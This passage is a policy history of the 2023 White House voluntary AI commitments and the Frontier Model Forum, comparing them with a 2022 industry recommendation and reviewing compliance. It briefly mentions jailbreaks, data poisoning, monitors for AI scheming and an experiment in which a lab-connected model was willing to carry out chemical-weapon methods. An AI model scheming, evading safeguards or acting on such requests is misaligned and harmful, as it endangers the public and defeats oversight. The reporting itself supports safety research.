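Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, defended the commitments mainly as a way to act quickly. Citing the government's failure to foresee the harms of social media, he said, "we've got to move fast—we cannot chase this technology", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies had a public text less than three months after the May meeting, while Congress usually takes far longer to pass a major law.

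Only seven companies signed, but Fist thought they included most of the organizations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier models, and he called their agreement meaningful. Some researchers had worried that antitrust law might limit competing companies' cooperation on safety. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement of sharing information might ease that worry.

As with the joint recommendation, there was a case for avoiding exact rules that might soon go out of date. The commitments describe model evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and Withers wrote that there was no straightforward way to find all of a model's dangerous capabilities. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the commitments gave policymakers "specific and concrete practices" to consider as they wrote laws.

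Critics mostly objected to what the commitments left out. O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. According to NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (Michigan Public, 2023), some of the companies would have their systems tested the following month at DEF CON, a hacking convention. Beyond that, it was unclear who the outside testers would be or who would choose them.

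Zients told NPR that the government would use "every lever that we have" to enforce the commitments, but he did not name any and added, "we do need legislation". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, responded in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that voluntary commitments were not enough and that Congress and regulators had to set enforceable rules.

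Morar and Trivedi, who worked at New America's Open Technology Institute, gave the companies some credit for "reasonably detailed statements of intent". They proposed independent audits, consequences for companies that missed their own standards, and target dates for watermarks and public reports. They also wanted advocates and academics to help write the standards, because the commitments let the companies decide when to consult them. They warned that self-regulation without enforcement might anger Congress into passing a bad law.

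As in 2022, uncertainty about how to measure harm was a reason to leave out exact tests, but not dates or audits. Fist applauded the commitments but also wanted ways for companies to prove they had kept them, especially on security, where a company may comply on paper without doing enough to reduce the risk.

Other critics worried about who had taken part. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that people with a financial stake in AI should join the conversation but not lead it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, thought established firms could "game" such agreements while newcomers had no say. The July text put little burden on newcomers, since it exempted models weaker than the best existing ones. Menaldo's concern would seem stronger if the commitments became a template for law. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft's president,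 Brad Smith, went further than the text by backing a licensing regime for highly capable models.

By late 2024 Trivedi was less positive, telling FedScoop that these were not "game-changing commitments". FedScoop noted that companies were likely working on many of the same issues anyway. This makes it difficult to credit the commitments for what the signatories did afterward, even where a company kept its promises.

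### After January 2025

Donald Trump won the November 2024 election after promising to repeal Biden's executive order. FedScoop then asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements that did not answer the question, and FedScoop reported no answer from the other seven. In its statement, IBM opposed burdensome regulation, including mandatory third-party audits, which were close to what Morar and Trivedi had wanted.

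A company's refusal to comment is poor evidence that it planned to abandon its promises, because companies had reason not to praise Biden's policies just before Trump took office. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals expected companies to keep investing in much of this work whatever happened to the commitments. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected federal pressure on companies to ease and safety to become a lower priority.

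Trump revoked the executive order after taking office in January 2025. The companies had made their commitments separately, with no clause about a change of president, so the revocation did not cancel them. On January 28, eight days after the inauguration, Amazon told the Brennan Center that it continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments". Google had sent a long account of its work on each of the eight commitments on January 17, while Biden was still in office.

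In early March 2025 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that the White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's website, where they had been on a "Transparency Hub" page that tracked the company's voluntary pledges. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied that the removal was not "a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he said, as quoted in People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

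The later record supports at least part of his reply. The November 2024 version of Anthropic's page (Anthropic, 2024) listed the commitments fourth among eight sets of pledges, and the August 2025 version also listed them fourth. Their return shows that Anthropic still publicly accepted them, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic was following them.

Removing the list would not have broken any of the eight commitments, because none requires a company to keep the text on its website, but it would have made the promise easier to forget. The Midas Project could catch the change because it was on a public page. If a company quietly cut its program for detecting insider threats, outsiders would have no similar change to notice.

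By July 2026 Anthropic separated its voluntary safety policy from a second framework, written to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations. Each section of its voluntary commitments page ends with a list of related pledges, and none of these lists includes the 2023 White House commitments. The section lists also omitted them in November 2024, when the full list at the bottom of the page included them, so the omission is not a sign that Anthropic had since dropped them.

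The official copy of the commitments is now on an archived version of Biden's White House website. The Trump administration has worked on its own voluntary arrangement for vetting frontier models before release. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all signed the 2023 commitments, attended a meeting in August 2026 to review a draft. According to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the White House had no plans to publish it, and only companies that might take part would know the details. The text of the 2023 commitments was public, so critics were able to find gaps in the scope clause.

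## The Frontier Model Forum

The second White House commitment called on each company to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI had co-written the 2022 joint recommendation, and the other three had endorsed it. All four companies published the same announcement. Google's version, *Frontier Model Forum*, credits the American and other governments with important work on AI safety but does not mention the White House commitments, although the Forum served as a way to keep the second one.

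They gave it four objectives:

- advance safety research, including independent and standardized evaluations of models
- identify best practices for developing and deploying models
- share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies
- support applications that help with society's greatest challenges

The last objective is close to the eighth White House commitment and repeats its examples of climate change and early cancer detection. The Forum no longer lists this objective. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now lists three mandates, which cover best practices and standards, safety science, and information sharing. The Forum concentrates on severe threats to public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The White House commitments were broader, since they also covered bias and privacy.

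### Membership and governance

The founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Members had to develop and deploy such models. This requirement is almost impossible to meet if taken literally, because a new model becomes an existing model as soon as a company deploys it, so it can no longer exceed the most advanced existing models.

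The current definition works better. A frontier model is now a general-purpose model that outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Suppose the best model on the market scores 95 but came out three months ago, and the best model that is at least a year old scores 80. If Birch AI, the fictional mid-sized company, releases a model that scores 85, it counts as a frontier model even though it is well behind the leader. The Forum says it wanted a definition that would let more companies contribute.

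In 2023 a member also had to show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to take part in joint projects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires a member to publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them. The member must give evidence that it reviews models' safety throughout their lifecycle, that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a launch, and that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties. It must also commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

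Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published its guidelines, but they cannot see the evidence it gives the Forum about its reviews. Because of the word "may", which the joint recommendation also used, a company could qualify even if its reviews have never delayed anything.

The founders planned a charter, an executive board and an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", and said they would consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design. The Forum became a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the usual category for trade associations. Chris Meserole runs it as executive director, overseen by an operating board of members' representatives, and members' fees fund it. The Forum's description of its structure does not mention an advisory board, the part of the plan most likely to give outsiders regular input.

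Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on May 20, 2024, according to the Forum's news list. Of the seven original signatories of the White House commitments, only Inflection is not a member.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers to study and test frontier models. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the four founding companies and several donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, contributed a little over $10 million. That amount is small for these companies, though useful to a small research group.

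The Forum's announcement of the Fund, reposted in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), calls it an important part of fulfilling the White House commitment to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. That description stretches the commitment somewhat, because the companies had promised to reward people who report weaknesses in their systems, while the Fund mainly supports new tests and red-teaming techniques. Better tests may help outsiders find weaknesses, but they do not provide a way to report them.

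The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 more recipients, who shared over $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors that look for signs of scheming in AI agents without access to the model's inner workings. The Fund also supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed to help determine whether models could enable malicious people to do dangerous work with viruses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* calls this a critical question for developers and regulators.

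The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, initially ran the Fund independently. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money itself since then, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum did not cause Meridian to close, but the change makes the Fund less independent of the companies whose models it helps to test, because their own association now awards the research grants.

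The Fund may also be running low. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a House subcommittee that June, the director said the Forum had allocated more than $10 million, about as much as the Fund started with. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles.

### Reports and shared methods

According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the Forum works on biology, cybersecurity, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's set of rules for severe risks. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an attacker break into a power grid's computers, and decides what level of that ability would call for extra safeguards. It then tests its models and adds the safeguards if one reaches that level.

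In April 2025 the Forum began a series of technical reports on frontier AI frameworks. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member has published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Readers can check this against the published frameworks, but the Forum's contribution to them is harder to determine because the report also links them to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate set of company pledges.

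One of the Forum's newest projects is a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the proposal to CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. If companies adopt such a scale, "severe" could mean roughly the same thing at Google as at OpenAI. A regulator could also require companies to report every jailbreak above a certain rating, which is difficult while each company rates them in its own way.

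The founders had promised "a public library" of evaluations and benchmarks, but in February 2026 the Forum expected some of its tools to be too sensitive to release. It was developing test datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve both legitimate research and weapons development. The concern is reasonable, since a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain hints about building one, but withholding the test prevents outsiders from judging its quality.

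### How members share information

The founders gave the Forum a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information among companies, governments and others. It took 20 months to produce an agreement. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all the members had signed, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

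| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, or harmful data that someone has slipped into a model's training text |
| Threats | Groups trying to gain unauthorized access to a model, and the methods they use |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously |

For example, Anthropic published research on several jailbreaks, and the Forum arranged for researchers at other member companies to be told about them. Those researchers could then try the jailbreaks on their own companies' models. If one worked, the company could train its model to resist it or build a filter to catch similar requests. The Forum did much the same with OpenAI's reports on people who misuse OpenAI's models.

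These were early trials. Anthropic published the jailbreaks anyway, so the example does not show that companies will share findings they would otherwise keep secret. The Forum also does not say whether the other companies heard about them before the public did, which would have given them time to fix their models.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) said that the Forum's members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Three months later, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* said that this information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but did not describe any of them.

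Recipients may use the information for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, they can use a jailbreak shared by a rival to strengthen their own safeguards or create training examples that correct a known safety problem, but not to improve their model's sales skills.

### Competition law and secrecy

Antitrust law allows competitors to cooperate in many ways, but it is strict about agreements to restrict supply or fix prices. Sharing safety information can raise this problem. For example, one member might warn the others that a model it will release in March can write working malware. The warning helps them prepare, but it also tells them what a competitor is about to sell and when. If two of them respond by agreeing to delay their own models, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel even if they describe it as a safety measure.

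The White House supported sharing in 2023, but the legal limits were evidently still unclear in June 2026, when Meserole asked for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to the government.

Meserole particularly wanted clarity about adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a competitor's outputs at industrial scale and against the competitor's terms of service. This is a safety problem because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and a commercial problem because a cheap copy takes customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect such copying through the Forum in April 2026, according to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. Preventing the copying serves both their interest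 in safety and their interest in limiting competition, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the sharing has stayed within proper limits.

Companies have other reasons to say little. A published list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and a detailed description of a flaw may reveal trade secrets. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part legally requires them to report incidents to a regulator. The Forum may well be right, but sharing information this way does little for verification if it works best when regulators cannot see what is shared.

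There is still a good argument for a private channel. In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a commenter on an online forum suggests that lawyers and communications staff may let researchers share sensitive safety work with other developers even when they would never approve its publication. The channel would then let other developers see more of this work without reducing what the public sees.

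### Who can hold a member to its word

The membership conditions bind six companies, all of which have signed the sharing agreement. It is less clear what the agreement requires. The Forum describes it as voluntary and says it "enables" members to share, so a company that discovers a jailbreak and tells nobody may not be breaking it. The restrictions on use seem firmer, and one member might be able to enforce them against another as a contract. But the full text is not public, as the same commenter pointed out, and it is unclear how, or whether, anyone would enforce the agreement.

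Outsiders cannot see what the members share. The Forum's reports give the categories and permitted uses, but not how many vulnerabilities the members passed on or how many they fixed. The Forum could probably publish both numbers without helping an attacker. The members can't check much either, because a company usually doesn't know what a competitor has found and kept to itself.

The published membership conditions give the Forum no power to audit, fine or expel members. Its bylaws may allow the board to remove a member, as trade associations' bylaws often do. But the board represents the members, so the companies would be judging one another. Expulsion could also backfire by cutting a careless company off from warnings about dangerous flaws. No company appears to have lost its membership. The six members Meserole named in June 2026 were the four founders plus Amazon and Meta.

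The arrangement did not include governments either, although the founders had included them in the original mandate. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments and hoped to include other frontier developers. Meserole noted that many developers already had their own voluntary channels to the US government.

### A lobby, or a place to write standards

On the day the Forum launched, Confino (2023) described it in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* as possibly the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Confino that any attempt by an organization to influence policy can count as lobbying, and that companies approach policymakers on behalf of their shareholders.

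The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific measures. But he advised policymakers to strengthen existing information channels instead of creating new ones. The Forum's May 2026 paper also warned against overly broad reporting requirements and recommended that the companies subject to them help define an incident. There are decent arguments for both positions. A regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the serious one. But narrower duties would also save the Forum's members work, and giving this advice counts as lobbying under Fagan's broad definition. The members can in any case lobby separately.

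Fagan expected lawmakers to approach the Forum "cautiously, but also take advantage of it", because developers know how they built their models and regulators will always be behind. He thought policymakers, not companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

This is also the best reply to the charge that the Forum substitutes for regulation. A law that requires companies to test for dangerous capabilities needs agreement about what to test and what counts as dangerous. Competitors have to work that out somewhere, and it is easier to write into law once several of them already use the same terms. Meserole pointed to work at INCITS, an American standards body, on a standard for managing frontier AI risks. The reply is much weaker if governments never turn the standards into law, because they then remain advice that the companies give themselves.

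Three of the Forum's members now want an organization that does more than the Forum. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called for an organization to test the most powerful systems before release. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight.

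*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. The authority they planned instead would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry largely because federal law requires most brokerage firms to join and a federal agency supervises FINRA. An AI body could copy FINRA's structure, but without a similar law, a company could leave if it disliked a ruling.

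That September, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere helped write the joint recommendation but does not belong to the Forum. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. In October, the White House and several leading companies released another voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described it as a path toward self-regulation.

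## How much of the 2022 text and coalition reappeared in 2023

The 2022 joint recommendation could have foreshadowed the 2023 documents in three ways. The later texts might contain similar ideas, the same organizations might have taken part, or the recommendation might have helped bring about the later documents. Readers can check the first two against published texts and lists of participants. Influence is harder to establish because it depends on what people had read and what they said in private.

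### Seven practices against eight commitments

The table matches each practice in the joint recommendation, as OpenAI published it, with the closest July 2023 commitment in the White House text. The commitments are numbered in the order they appear in that text.

| 2022 practice | Nearest 2023 commitment | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish usage guidelines that prohibit harmful uses | Public reports (6) | Companies report inappropriate uses but need not prohibit them |
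| Enforce the guidelines, for example with rate limits, filters, application approval or monitoring | None, though companies share information on attempts to get around safeguards (2) | No promise to police customers |
| Evaluate models, reduce bias in training text and train away unsafe behavior | Red-teaming (1) and research on societal risks (7) | Testing has named subjects; work on bias becomes mostly testing and research |
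| Document known weaknesses and give safety advice | Public reports (6) | Reports add test results but cover only new models within scope |
| Build diverse teams and seek broad input | Outside experts (1) and contact with civil society and academia (2) | Nothing on who works at the company |
| Publicly disclose lessons about safety and misuse | Information sharing (2) and public reports (6) | Part of the sharing moves to a forum of companies |
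| Treat all labor with respect | None | Omitted |

Evaluation, documentation of weaknesses and concern about bias carried over best from the 2022 text. The reports called for in 2023 improve on the 2022 version because they should describe the tests as well as the weaknesses. A careful reader may then notice if a company never tested for a particular danger.

The rules for customers were much more limited in 2023. Suppose a landlord wants to use a model to sort applicants by religion. The 2022 joint recommendation advised the provider to prohibit this use and have a system to enforce the ban. Under the 2023 White House commitments, the provider commits only to reporting which uses are inappropriate, and only for new models within scope.

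Companies continued to police their customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), for a hearing that May, that the company used automated detection and human review to find violations. The 2023 commitments may have omitted such monitoring for a practical reason, since Meta published the weights of some of its models and could not have kept a promise to monitor everyone who downloaded them. It would also have been odd for OpenAI to promise application approval in July, since it had abandoned the practice in March.

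The missing labor standards are harder to explain innocently. TIME had published its investigation of OpenAI's Kenyan contractor six months earlier, so the companies can hardly have overlooked the subject. The White House text mentions workers once, in the commitment on great challenges, where companies agree to support training that helps students and workers "prosper from the benefits of AI". Such training does not help workers whose job is to label descriptions of child abuse.

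Four of the eight commitments have no real counterpart in the joint recommendation: protecting model weights, rewarding people who report weaknesses, marking AI-generated content and addressing society's greatest challenges. The red-teaming commitment is also newer than the table suggests, because only one of its five subjects, bias, appears in the 2022 text. The joint recommendation did list "insecure code" as a weakness worth documenting, but that concerns customers who unknowingly receive code with vulnerabilities. The White House commitment also covers models that help attackers find vulnerabilities in other people's code.

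### From misbehaving customers to dangerous abilities

In 2022 the typical danger was a customer who used a model for spam or fraud. A provider could wait for signs of abuse, close the account and learn from the case. Some victims would lose money before the provider acted, but the damage from any one account was usually limited.

Closing accounts after misuse works badly for a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A single success could be catastrophic, and closing accounts doesn't stop someone who has stolen the weights. The developer therefore has to find out what the model can do before releasing it, and has to protect the weights from theft. Most of the new safety and security items in the White House text follow this logic.

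*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere's research lab, sets out the reasoning: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people have it, and models can spread quickly. The paper cites as an early sign an experiment in which researchers connected a language model to the internet and a remotely controlled chemistry lab. In some cases the model was willing to outline and carry out workable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

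The paper did not describe models already on the market as severe risks to public safety, but it said the next generation might be. This makes it easier to understand why the July scope clause exempted models no more powerful than GPT-4. If the main worry is an ability that no existing model has, the danger lies in models more powerful than the existing ones.

The clause makes much less sense for the dangers raised in 2022, because a scammer doesn't need the world's most powerful model to write a convincing email. The July commitments covered fewer models than the joint recommendation, which applied to every provider of language models, however weak the model. They had more force, though, since the recommendation didn't oblige any provider to do anything.

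Cohere's Aidan Gomez never fully accepted the change of emphasis. "It's not new risk, it's very amplified existing risk," he said in Axios' *Cohere CEO good regulation will make for better business* (2023), an interview published six days after his company made the White House commitments. He meant misinformation, large phishing campaigns and leaks of private data. He wanted governments to specify safeguards for particular uses, such as medicine and law. This is close to the 2022 advice that providers name the fields where language models need extra scrutiny.

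### Who came back

| Organization | Joint recommendation, 2022 | White House commitments | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Author | July 2023 | Founder |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | Endorsers | July 2023 | Founders |
| Cohere | Author | September 2023 | Not a member |
| AI21 Labs | Author | Not a signatory | Not a member |
| CRFM and CSET (research centers) | Endorsers | Not signatories | Not members |
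| Amazon, Meta | No role | July 2023 | Joined in May 2024 |
| Inflection | No role | July 2023 | Not a member |

The Forum's founders were OpenAI and the three companies that had endorsed the joint recommendation. This looks like more than coincidence, since these four had only a 1 in 35 chance of being chosen at random from the seven companies that made commitments in July.

The same four companies had sent their chief executives to the White House meeting in May 2023, so the administration already regarded them as a group. Few companies could build a leading language model in either year, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Anyone gathering the main developers would probably have chosen a similar list, even without the joint recommendation.

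The overlap also consists mostly of endorsers, which had promised nothing in 2022. Two of the three authors and both research centers are missing from the Forum. Percy Liang had wanted more voices from academia and civil society, but in 2023 only companies signed the commitments or joined the Forum, and academia and civil society were groups they might consult.

Google's involvement in both projects may also exaggerate the continuity between them. According to VentureBeat's *What development of LLM best practices from Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs*, the 2022 endorser was Google Cloud Platform, the division that supplied Cohere with computing power. OpenAI's page lists the endorser only as Google. In Google's published version of the Forum's founding announcement, the company's statement came from Kent Walker, its president of global affairs. If VentureBeat was right, different parts of Google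 may have backed the 2022 recommendations and the Forum for different reasons.

### Cohere's later promises

Cohere signed both the September version of the White House commitments and the Canadian government's voluntary code of conduct for AI. That October, in a written submission to senators titled *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), the company said it was the only developer of large language models to have signed both. It did not mention the joint recommendation, although the submission was a natural place to promote it.

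In its submission, Cohere called the attention to existential risk a distraction, and perhaps "a convenient distraction for incumbents". It asked for rules based on company size and results, and encouraged the government to buy AI from newer firms. Cohere had a commercial interest in these positions because it was competing with much richer companies. But its view of the risks matched what it had helped write in 2022, before it had much reason to complain about the Forum.

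In May 2024, Cohere joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable. Cohere (2025) published *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* in February 2025. Its approach to thresholds is unusual in that Cohere considers a model safe enough to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from its previous models.

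Suppose Cohere's last model gave harmful answers to 4 percent of a set of test questions. A new model with the same rate can launch, but one with a rate of 10 percent has to wait. The rule stops known problems from getting worse, but it doesn't test whether 4 percent was acceptable. It would also miss a dangerous new ability that none of the tests measure. Cohere concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It argues that research on catastrophic abilities is immature, and that studies of biological risk, for example, often fail to compare a language model with an ordinary internet search. That is a fair criticism of the research, but weak evidence leaves the size of the risk uncertain.

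Much of Cohere's framework resembles the joint recommendation. Cohere tests for discriminatory outputs and insecure code, publishes model cards and revokes the access of accounts that abuse its models. But many customers run the models on their own computers, where Cohere can't see their data or monitor for abuse, so it asks them to do the monitoring. Cohere co-wrote the joint recommendation in the hope that its practices would be useful however a company released its models, but the monitoring practice turned out to be hard for Cohere itself to follow.

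The framework also mentions data annotation, the kind of work the 2022 practice on labor addressed. It lists outside annotation firms as a possible weakness in the supply chain, along with data poisoning and model theft. The joint recommendation had also used the phrase "supply chain", but to say that labelers deserve respect.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Cohere 25 percent for sharing information with other companies and government bodies, because Cohere's framework did not specifically name authorities among the outsiders it works with. This seems slightly harsh, because Cohere mentioned cooperating with international AI safety institutes, several of which belong to governments. However, Cohere did not promise to share any specific information with them.

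Cohere has since moved closer to governments as a supplier. In March 2025, Cohere (2025) advised the Trump administration to make AI adoption "a centerpiece" of its plans. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a partnership that Gomez linked to transforming public services. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities*, the company may also do research with Britain's AI Security Institute. These agreements could help officials better understand Cohere's models, but the research under the UK memorandum is optional.

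### AI21 Labs

AI21 Labs is not among the 16 companies that made the White House commitments. The July signatories were all American, as O'Brien and Miller reported, but the White House included Cohere, a Canadian company, and Stability AI, a British one, in September, so AI21's base in Tel Aviv can't fully explain its absence. It is unclear whether anyone invited AI21.

AI21 still hosts its own copy of the text it wrote with OpenAI. That copy later appeared under a banner for Maestro, an AI21 system that plans complex tasks and coordinates the steps. AI21 had meanwhile stopped requiring additional approval before customers released their applications, so at least two of the three authors moved away from a control they had suggested in 2022. Because AI21 was not on the White House list, the public could not hold it to those commitments, but its absence does not show that it cared less about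 safety or made no other promises.

### Did the first text influence the others?

Neither the White House text nor the Forum's announcement mentions the joint recommendation. Both are short, so the omission alone proves little. But the White House text does name a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. In their announcement, the Forum's founders thanked the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly rich countries, and praised the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. OpenAI helped write that announcement and could easily have mentioned its own earlier work.

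Participants did occasionally mention the joint recommendation elsewhere. Altman cited it to support a sentence about OpenAI's efforts to foster dialogue and collaboration. *Frontier AI Regulation* cites it among practices that developers could try out and that "could evolve into best practices and standards". The joint recommendation could plausibly have influenced later rules this way, but the paper came out in the same month as the White House commitments and describes only a possibility, so it can't show that this had happened.

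Cohere may have come closest to connecting the two texts. Plushcap's *Cohere joins enterprise-focused cohort on White House AI commitments*, a summary of the company's September 2023 blog post, mentions Cohere's work with industry peers on best practices for deploying language models, presumably the joint recommendation. But mentioning that work alongside the new commitments is not the same as saying it led to them.

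The similar passages are also weak evidence that the White House commitments drew on the joint recommendation, because almost any safety document would recommend testing a product and telling users about its flaws. A shared unusual item would be stronger evidence. The most unusual items in the joint recommendation were probably application approval and the labeler's right to opt out of a task, and neither reappeared in the White House commitments.

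Other sources explain more of the 2023 text. The best documented is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and reducing the risks of AI, because the commitments name it. Altman said in his testimony that OpenAI was studying how to apply it. But Ee and O'Brien note that documents like the framework often place national security alongside privacy and fairness, whereas the commitments put safety and security first. The framework therefore does not explain the new emphasis on weapons and theft.

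JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* says the 2023 commitments echo the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. This claim also rests on resemblance, but it is easier to believe because the White House would have been drawing on its own work. The Partnership on AI's work on safety protocols may have influenced the Forum, whose founders said they hoped to build on such efforts.

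OpenAI's own practices seem a stronger candidate. By the time of Altman's testimony, the company had already done much of what it would promise in July:

- Outside experts had red-teamed GPT-4, including for information related to weapons.
- The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had made a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own.
- OpenAI had controls against insiders who might leak its models, and it shared the weights only with Microsoft.
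- It paid researchers who reported security flaws. A separate channel took reports of unsafe answers, but Altman did not mention a reward for those.

Altman also proposed that the government consider licensing or registering the most capable models, with requirements to test them internally and externally and publish the results. The July commitments include testing and publication but not licensing. He added that he had met the president and vice president that month and looked forward to announcing "meaningful steps" with the administration, which suggests that talks were already under way.

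Political pressure helps explain why the commitments took this form across seven companies, most of which had different practices from OpenAI's. Ee and O'Brien report that two senators had proposed a bill to examine whether AI could help people develop biological weapons. Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The government had also briefed the companies on cybersecurity, according to Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser. These concerns closely match the commitments to test for weapons risks and protect model weights, neither of which comes from the 2022 text.

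The joint recommendation may still have had an influence, even if nobody copied its wording. OpenAI had already agreed on a safety text with competitors and obtained public support for it from the three companies with which it would found the Forum. People who have worked together once often find it easier the second time. However, no participant seems to have publicly credited the earlier collaboration.

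## Were the 2023 commitments kept? A 16-company study and the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The White House did not set up any way to check whether companies kept the 2023 commitments, so researchers, journalists and campaigners tried to do it. The most detailed attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed about their own behavior. The average score was a little over 50%. In March 2025, after the study's cutoff date but before its publication, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. This let critics argue over the much simpler question of whether Google had published a report it had promised.

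### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Most of the commitments do not specify how much a company must do to keep them, so Wang and colleagues had to decide. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from a passage of the original text. For example, they split one sentence about societal risks into four indicators: empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, and protecting children. They scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, for 480 scores in all, giving one point if the company's own public documents showed that it had done what the passage described and zero if they did not.

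The researchers used documents that were public by December 31, 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards and usage policies. They excluded leaks and journalism, partly so that each company would control its own score. They also used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for documents they had missed, and then read what it found. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI or Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic.

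Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 pairs and gave a source and a quotation for each decision. When they disagreed, all four discussed the case until they agreed on a score. They published every score with its justification, so readers can dispute individual points.

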